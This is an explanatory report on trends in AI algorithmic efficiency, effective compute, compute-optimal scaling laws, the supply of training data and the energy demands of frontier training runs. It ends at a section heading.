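A dense model would usually perform better than a sparse model with the same total number of parameters, so the sparse model is not thirty times as efficient. A fair comparison holds performance constant. Drawing on earlier studies, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the saving from sparse designs at about a factor of two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

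### Training procedures and formal complexity

Training procedures have become more elaborate. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes this change in public text collections. OpenWebText, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a separately trained classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Developers have also added reinforcement learning and other post-training phases. Nobody can combine these steps into a single measure of complexity, and an extra step can reduce the compute a model needs.

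In computer science, complexity describes how the number of steps in an algorithm grows with the size of the problem. Quicksort takes on the order of n log n steps on average to sort a list of n items, while many simpler methods take n². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps against a trillion. Higher complexity in this sense means a less efficient algorithm.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that this analysis is impractical for deep learning. Sorting has an exact solution, and its difficulty can be measured by the length of the list, but a neural network gives approximate answers to problems such as recognising images, which have no comparable measure of difficulty. Researchers therefore measure the training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of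 that amount, so it doubles when the compute needed halves.

### The first estimates

Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency by retraining open-source versions of well-known image classifiers. They trained each network for 90 passes through the images, but counted only the passes it needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, where an answer was correct if any of five guesses was right. They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed by then.

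The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7× a year. Some of the gains came from more complex networks. GoogLeNet needed about 2.6 times as many operations as AlexNet for each pass through the training images, but only one-eleventh as many passes, so its total compute was about a quarter of AlexNet's.

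The result depends on details of the original run. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied on published results instead of new training runs. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, data and error on standard texts, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more useful over time:

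effective parameters = N × e^(at)

effective data = D × e^(bt)

Here t is time in years, and a and b are fitted growth rates. Because compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b. The researchers found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew almost 3× a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. Even so, they attributed more of the improvement in language models to more compute than to better algorithms.

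Newer models usually also have more compute, so this approach does not cleanly separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead researcher, accepts that this could be a serious flaw. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

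### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how the compute needed changed. The components included the activation function, the encoding of word positions and the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters). Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold gain.

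The researchers then trained both kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower level that takes more compute to reach.

A difference in scaling exponents produces this pattern. Suppose that, apart from an error that no model can remove, the error of an LSTM is proportional to C^(−α) and that of a Transformer to C^(−β), where C is training compute. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(β/α). The Transformer's gain is therefore:

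gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but it rises tenfold with each 10,000-fold increase in compute if β is 25% larger than α. Other changes to Transformers after 2017 barely affected the exponent, so their benefit was roughly the same at every scale.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1× a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues do, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The two largest contributions both depend on scale and make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold.

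The 352-fold figure is much less certain than the experimental results behind it. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the exponent would change it greatly. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. The experiments give stronger evidence that the gain rises with scale than that it is this large at the frontier.

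Scale-dependent efficiency gains also make the rate of progress depend on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of sparse Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to dense Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

### Why recent estimates disagree

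Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data. For Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han trained combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, only a third of what the two separate gains would give if multiplied together. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text as well.

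Other researchers have estimated efficiency from the benchmark scores of released models, which include some of the effects of post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then estimated efficiency in three steps:

1. Within a family of models trained with the same methods, measure how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute. The average slope across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168.
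2. Use this slope to remove the effect of compute from the scores of the leading models. The remaining improvement was 0.297 units a year.
3. Convert that improvement into an equivalent amount of compute: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6× a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope. It is 4× a year using the Llama 2 models alone and about 20× using the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

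A simpler method is to choose a capability level and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the risks of advanced AI, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average across capability levels gives an efficiency gain of about 60× a year, while the median gives 16×. The estimates can be very wrong when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain per month, or 240-million-fold per year.

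In February 2026, Ho's best guess for the whole training process, including data and post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He stressed that this was a judgement that might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a lower guess of about 4× a year, made in 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| What was compared | Period | Growth in efficiency per year |
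|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Language models' error on standard texts | 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Model designs, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Model designs and public data, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Capability scores from many benchmarks | models to 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Least compute needed for a capability level | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
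| Whole training process (best guess) | 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The lowest rates come from controlled experiments with small models and public methods, which miss gains from developers' private data and gains that appear only at scale. The highest come from benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, including the roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to early reasoning models. Developers can also tune models for benchmarks without improving them as much at other work.

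Distillation can inflate the benchmark-based rates further. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho and Denain's team excluded models known to be distilled and still found a rate of 6× a year.

A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to explain by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are broadly similar. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain part of the difference, but Ho was not convinced that they explain all of it. For pretraining, a gain of 2× to 4× a year fits most of the evidence. A higher rate for the whole training process since 2024 is plausible, but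 nobody outside the companies has the post-training data to confirm it.

### When effective compute is a valid measure

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is an estimate of how much compute developers would have needed to get the same result with older methods. Hernandez and Brown calculated that it grew 7.5-million-fold for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

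Both numbers are uncertain. The first relied on the original estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI has since cut sharply. Using the 14,000-fold growth from AlexNet to GNMT instead gives a product of 350,000. The second came from small image classifiers, but Hernandez and Brown applied it to game-playing and language systems. They thought it was probably too low for those systems, because the compute needed to reach a given level of machine translation performance had fallen 61-fold in three years.

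The same calculation for recent years gives a wide range. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, or about 760,000-fold in five years. If efficiency instead grows 10× a year, effective compute grows 50× a year, or about 310-million-fold in five years. The uncertainty about efficiency alone changes the five-year result by a factor of about 400.

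Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that efficiency multiplied by compute can be used only if capability depends on that product alone. A developer with twice the efficiency and half the compute should then get the same result at any scale. Efficiency gains that depend on scale violate this condition.

If a Transformer's scaling exponent is 25% larger than an LSTM's and training compute grows 5× a year, the Transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by 5^0.25, or about 1.5×, a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Effective compute, meaning the compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer's performance, therefore grows 7.5× a year. But the 1.5× gain would stop if training compute stopped growing. A forecaster who treated it as independent progress would overestimate what researchers, or AI systems doing their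 work, could achieve without larger training runs.

Multiplying compute by an efficiency estimate is safest over short periods, for one kind of task, and when the estimate comes from about the same scale as the models in question. It also requires counting compute consistently. Gains from distillation, for example, do not help a developer surpass the best model that its largest budget can produce.

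The measure also omits software that makes chips run faster without reducing the number of operations, though this may matter little for recent work. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as quickly as possible. It finds that such software contributed only a factor of 1.1 to the speed-up between 2024 and 2026, and that nearly all the rest came from fewer operations. However, the contest began with highly optimised code, so earlier gains from such software may have been larger.

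### Whether efficiency reduces the use of compute

A more efficient method lets a developer get the same model for less money, or a better model for the same amount. Total compute use can then fall or rise. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When it is large enough to raise total use, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient use of coal had increased coal consumption.

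The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency rises by a factor m while chip prices stay the same, so that a unit of effective compute costs 1/m as much. If the price elasticity of demand is e, ignoring the minus sign, buyers want m^e times as much effective compute. Each unit takes only 1/m as many operations, so:

change in physical compute = m^(e − 1)

Total use rises if e is greater than one. The table shows the effect of a threefold gain in efficiency.

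| Elasticity of demand | Effective compute bought | Physical compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 0.6× |
| 1.0 | 3.0× | 1.0× |
| 1.5 | 5.2× | 1.7× |
| 2.0 | 9.0× | 3.0× |

Recent trends look like a strong rebound effect. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5× a year even as chips and algorithms have improved. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×, the price of effective compute falls about 4.5-fold a year, while the amount developers use in a training run grows 15-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply a demand elasticity of 1.8. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, the implied elasticity is 1.4.

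Neither figure is a true elasticity, which would require everything except price to stay fixed. Over the same period, AI companies raised far more money, gained users and competed harder. Cunningham and colleagues note that the companies fund their spending largely from outside investment rather than revenue. Budgets might have grown almost as fast even if algorithms had not improved.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, argue that cheaper inference may raise total demand, a rebound effect. They cite an estimate that the cost per unit of inference fell 90% in 18 months. Use would have to grow more than tenfold in that time for spending to rise. OpenAI's inference spending grew more than fourfold in 2025. If its unit costs fell at the estimated pace, its use of inference grew about 19-fold. But its models also became more capable, so some of that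 demand would have come without lower prices.

Efficiency saves compute when extra performance has little value. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) distinguishes work that keeps improving with more effective compute from work that soon reaches a limit. In DawnBench, a contest that illustrates the second case, entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60. Someone who needed only that classifier had no reason to spend the savings on training it again.

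Frontier developers usually have other uses for the compute they save. Better post-training helped OpenAI build GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, but the power capacity of the company's computing fleet roughly tripled in 2025 as it ran more experiments and served more users. Scale-dependent methods give developers another reason to expand, because the savings are largest for those with the largest training runs.

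## How compute and data drive each other

A developer that uses more training compute has to increase the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or both. The best split between the two determines how much data the developer needs. Developers can also use compute to produce data, by having models write text or attempt problems and training later models on the output.

### How much data a compute budget calls for

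Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted numbers.

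Training is compute-optimal when N and D give the lowest possible loss for a fixed compute budget, C = 6ND. Under that budget, a model that is 1% larger can process about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, the benefit of the extra parameters exactly cancels the harm from the missing tokens:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted values of α and β are similar, so both exponents are close to one half. The best model size and the best number of tokens therefore each grow roughly as the square root of compute.

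Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found 0.73, which would put most new compute into larger models. Part of the difference comes from the training schedule. Developers gradually shrink the parameter updates over a training run, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. Results measured partway through a run were therefore worse than those of a run planned to end at that point. This made short training runs look less effective than they are.

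To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but the third of its three methods, fitting the formula directly, implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published chart and traced the discrepancy to rounded constants and a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods.

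If D = 20N, then C = 120N² and D = √(10C/3). The table applies this to several budgets.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 5.0 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 300 trillion |

If compute grows 5× a year, this rule implies that the number of tokens grows √5×, or about 2.2×, a year. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) found that the training datasets of language models had grown 2.4× a year since 2010, with a 95% interval of about 1.9× to 3.0×.

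### Why developers exceed 20 tokens per parameter

The rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Training a smaller model on more tokens, which developers call overtraining, can reach the same loss and produces a model that costs less to run.

Under the corrected constants, with training compute near 10²⁵ FLOP, a model with half the parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens, which takes about 25% more training compute. The smaller model then uses half as much compute for each token it processes for users, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 8 trillion tokens of use.

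Llama 3.1-405B had 39 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the much smaller Llama 3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions were still improving at 15 trillion tokens, in proportion to the logarithm of the token count. Sparse models also have a higher best ratio of tokens to parameters when only active parameters are counted. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which better data lowered the best ratio.

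Overtraining makes text run short sooner. At a fixed compute budget, raising the ratio fivefold means using √5 times as many tokens.

### How much text exists

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of public human-written text as follows:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
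3. Between 10% and 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, is good enough for training.
4. Developers can train on the same text several times, which multiplies its value by up to about five.

The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion includes repetition, so distinct usable text is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens. An informal projection from 2026 implies a similar amount of text, since it assumes up to 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text.

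The stock of training text grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate growth of 0–10% a year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 3%, compared with fourfold annual growth in pretraining compute. In Villalobos and colleagues' median forecast, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP uses the whole stock in 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032). With fivefold overtraining, a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would do so a year earlier.

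These dates deserve some scepticism, because the first version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The researchers had assumed that half of it had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text works better, which raised the estimate of available text fivefold. They also showed that training on the same text repeatedly does little harm, which raised the estimate another two to five times.

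Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the stock the largest developers have used, because those developers no longer publish the size of their datasets. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which is well within the stock. The outside estimate for the largest runs of 2026 implies about 170 trillion tokens, including repeats.

Private text could add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would raise serious privacy and legal problems. The text is also split among competing companies.

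### What repeated text is worth

The estimate that repetition multiplies the stock of training text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes, or epochs, over the same text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

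They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The table shows the results.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 66% |
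| 40 | 14.9 × U | 37% |
| No limit | 16 × U | – |

Other kinds of data can also supplement a limited supply of text. In the same study, adding Python code to the training data was equivalent to doubling the number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

The formula wrongly predicts that more repetition never makes a model worse. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but, according to Kim and colleagues, removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

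Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, went back to the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens at full value, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is:

P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. The researchers then trained the best model according to each formula, using 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The last column gives perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty as roughly a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

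| Source of the formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers short of data to use most extra compute for more passes over the same data. Lovelace and colleagues found that above a certain compute budget, a larger model with fewer passes did better. They attribute the disagreement to a choice in the earlier study's analysis.

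### Spending more compute on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters overfitted and therefore did worse than one with 600 million.

Two changes made extra compute useful again. One was much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, towards a limit of 3.43. The other change was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Ensembling models with 300 million parameters lowered the limit to 3.27. Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the estimated limit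 for larger models combined in larger ensembles.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute such gains require, using 100 million tokens. With the method of Lovelace and colleagues, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and other settings to each model's size and added ensembles, which lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much.

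A compute-optimal run that makes one pass over 100 million tokens needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The best result therefore took more than 30,000 times that much compute. The extra compute does improve the model, but very inefficiently.

Epoch AI estimates that if training data at the frontier are capped at 300 trillion tokens while models keep growing, the gains will level off at what about 100 times more compute would have given with enough data. In the Chinchilla formula, such a limit arises because model size and data each account for about half of the loss that scaling can remove when compute is split optimally between them. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would therefore remove only about half of that loss. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal run would need about 56 times more compute to achieve the same reduction.

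All the experiments on repetition and ensembles used small models. Kim and colleagues' main tests used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock. They expect the gains to persist with more data, based on a trend across several dataset sizes, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

### Text written by models

Models can produce almost any amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. They estimate that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, contains about that many high-quality words in total.

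Model-written text is also much cheaper than text written by paid workers. The researchers calculate that 10 million people typing all day would write 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B could generate that much text with about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost around $70 million at Grok 4's training cost per FLOP. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even ten times that cost would be a tiny fraction of the wages.

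The compute needed to produce synthetic training data depends mainly on how much of the generated text is kept. If all the text is kept, using one model to generate training text for another of the same size adds only a third to the training compute, because inference needs no backward pass. If a filter keeps only one token in ten, generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training on the tokens kept.

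Quality is the harder problem. When researchers train each new model on the previous model's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which is known as model collapse. Rare words and unusual facts are easily lost because each model generates them less often than they occur in its training data. Villalobos and colleagues describe several studies in which mixing in human text or using more varied data reduced these effects.

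Training on model output can help even when it adds no new information about the world. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, then trained a second model of the same design on the first one's output, and the second had a lower loss. They also distilled an ensemble of eight such models into a single one, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. In both cases, they used extra compute to get more out of the same original data.

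### Reinforcement learning and data from users

Synthetic data has worked best where a computer can check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from automatically generated geometry problems, without human proofs. The rules of the game or the logic of the proof supply information the model did not already have.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models also uses compute to produce new training data. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a program grades the attempts, which serve as the data. The roughly tenfold saving in pretraining compute from early reasoning models suggests that this can be very worthwhile.

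However, the method needs a supply of problems whose solutions can be checked reliably. The problems must also be neither too hard nor too easy for the model, because a pass-or-fail grade teaches it little if all its attempts fail or all succeed. A single grade for a whole attempt also carries much less information than a text, where each token gives the model a correct answer to predict.

There is a deeper dispute about what this training adds. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, cites signs that it mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already had. If so, more attempts would eventually stop helping unless pretraining also improved. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have kept most of their scaling laws for reinforcement learning private, so the published evidence cannot settle the dispute.

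Users are another source of data. A company that serves more people collects more questions, corrections and code, some of which is new human-made data. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that models will eventually have to learn from such interactions, or from experiments in the real world, to go beyond human knowledge. But they don't measure how much user data improves a model, and privacy rules limit its use.

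### A reinforcing loop or a costly substitution

Compute and data form a reinforcing loop only if the data that compute produces leads to more compute or to better data in the next round. Data can lead to more compute indirectly. A larger supply makes a larger training run more worthwhile, which may persuade a company to pay for one, and a better model can bring in revenue that pays for chips.

Models can generate better training data for later models when their answers can be checked. A better model solves harder problems, and its correct solutions help train a model that solves still harder ones. AlphaZero improved this way without any human games. The process is more limited for general language models because people or other models must keep supplying new problems and ways to grade them.

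For ordinary text, the evidence better fits the view that developers can replace data with compute, but need a lot of compute to do so. Repetition, ensembles and rewriting all get more out of the same text, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, treats data as something a developer buys and finds that, as its price rises, the best plan shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes over them. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI raises economic output, which generates data. The strength of that loop is unknown because there are hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data.

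### The projected shortfall in 2028

The informal 2026 projection puts the largest training run of 2028 at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, based on 3 GW of chips running for three months. It assumes a very sparse model whose best ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter. Training such a model with that much compute would take about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the assumed supply of 200 trillion.

The shortfall depends heavily on the ratio, as the next table shows for the same compute and supply.

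| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 260 trillion | 1.3× |
| 40 (dense model, from Meta's Llama 3 tests) | 370 trillion | 1.8× |
| 120 (moderately sparse) | 630 trillion | 3.2× |
| 240 (very sparse) | 890 trillion | 4.5× |

A developer can choose a less sparse model if data are scarce, and the projection's author agrees that sparsity helps less then. The author expects developers to respond to a 4.5-fold data shortfall by making the model 2.1 times larger than would otherwise be best and training on the data 2.1 times. Without the shortage, compute and sparsity together would have made the 2028 run equivalent to about 30 times the largest run of 2026, but the author guesses that the shortage reduces this to about 20 times.

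One critic replied that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have, and that images, video and code from users of subsidised products could make the supply much larger than 200 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues' rough estimates give this some support. They put images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, but doubted that these would be enough to prevent a shortage. The same critic also gave two reasons the shortage could be worse. A newer scaling law implies that the best ratio rises with compute, and a token of code may reduce the loss on ordinary text less than a token of prose does. The author answered that the newer law is extrapolated from runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, millions of times smaller than the projected run.

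Better methods could also reduce the need for data. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* observes that people learn from far less text than models do, so it must be possible to make models much more data-efficient, although nobody can say when developers will do it.

Repetition alone could cover most of the gap in 2028. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 4.5 passes over the same data are worth about as much as 4.1 times that amount of fresh text, a loss of less than 10%. The true loss could be greater, because the formula leaves out overfitting. In the projection, the shortfall grows to 15-fold by 2031, when 15 passes would be worth only about 10 times the amount in fresh text.

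## How compute and energy drive each other

Developers can train on the same text several times, but each pass uses additional electricity. Growth in training compute therefore raises demand for power, and delays in supplying it can slow that growth. Some researchers argue that AI will make power easier to supply, which would allow compute to grow further.

### The energy of a training run

The energy a run uses depends on its compute, the efficiency of its chips and the overhead of the data centre:

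energy = C ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation) × overhead

A joule is the energy of one watt for one second. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and draws at most 700 watts, so its peak efficiency is 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. For the overhead, Epoch AI multiplied three factors when it estimated the energy used to train Grok 4:

- 2.03 for the other computing equipment, such as network switches.
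- 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. Engineers call this ratio, a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, power usage effectiveness (PUE).
- 0.75 because the average draw during training is about three-quarters of the maximum.

The product is 1.83. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation therefore uses:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.41 × 10¹² × 0.4) × 1.83 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 450 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

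Spread over 100 days, the training run draws an average of about 190 MW and requires about 146,000 H100s. The site needs a capacity of about 250 MW because it has to supply the maximum draw.

| Utilisation | H100-hours | Energy | Average power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 468 million | 600 GWh | 250 MW |
| 40% | 351 million | 450 GWh | 190 MW |
| 50% | 281 million | 360 GWh | 150 MW |
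| 57% (Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4) | 246 million | 310 GWh | 130 MW |

The true range is probably narrower, since chips draw less power while they wait for data and the calculation ignores this.

If Grok 4's training run used all of Colossus, it averaged about 250 MW over its 51 days. The run used about 240 times as much energy as GPT-3's training but performed 1,600 times as many operations. Energy per operation therefore fell by a factor of 6.6 in five years, because chips improved and utilisation rose.

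### How fast the power of training runs grows

More efficient chips reduce the energy a run needs, and a longer run spreads that energy over more time. The power needed for the largest run therefore grows as follows:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency has improved 40% a year for leading AI chips and 26% a year for a broader set of chips used in machine learning. The next table uses a value between the two, 34% a year (1.34×).

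| Compute growth | Run-length growth | Power growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 5× | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| 5× | 1.15× | 3.2× |
| 5× | none | 3.7× |

Epoch AI also measured the trend directly from the power of training clusters, and found growth of 2.2× a year. Average power rose from about 4 MW for GPT-3 to 250 MW for Grok 4 in just over five years, which is the same rate. This rate agrees with the first row, which uses the growth in compute among the top 10 models since 2018, but is slower than the 2.7× in the second row, which uses the more recent estimate of 5× a year. Rising utilisation and the switch to 8-bit numbers could explain the difference, since both increase the FLOP a chip performs more than the power it draws.

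*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, forecasts that the power drawn by the largest training run will grow 2.2× to 2.9× a year and reach 4–16 GW by 2030. It expects run length to grow only 10–20% a year over that period. The upper end of the power forecast assumes that developers will respond to the limit on run length by building larger clusters, though they might instead accept slower growth in compute. The forecast also extrapolates demand without modelling supply in detail, and Epoch AI is not certain that so much power can be available by 2030.

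### One run, one site and the whole sector

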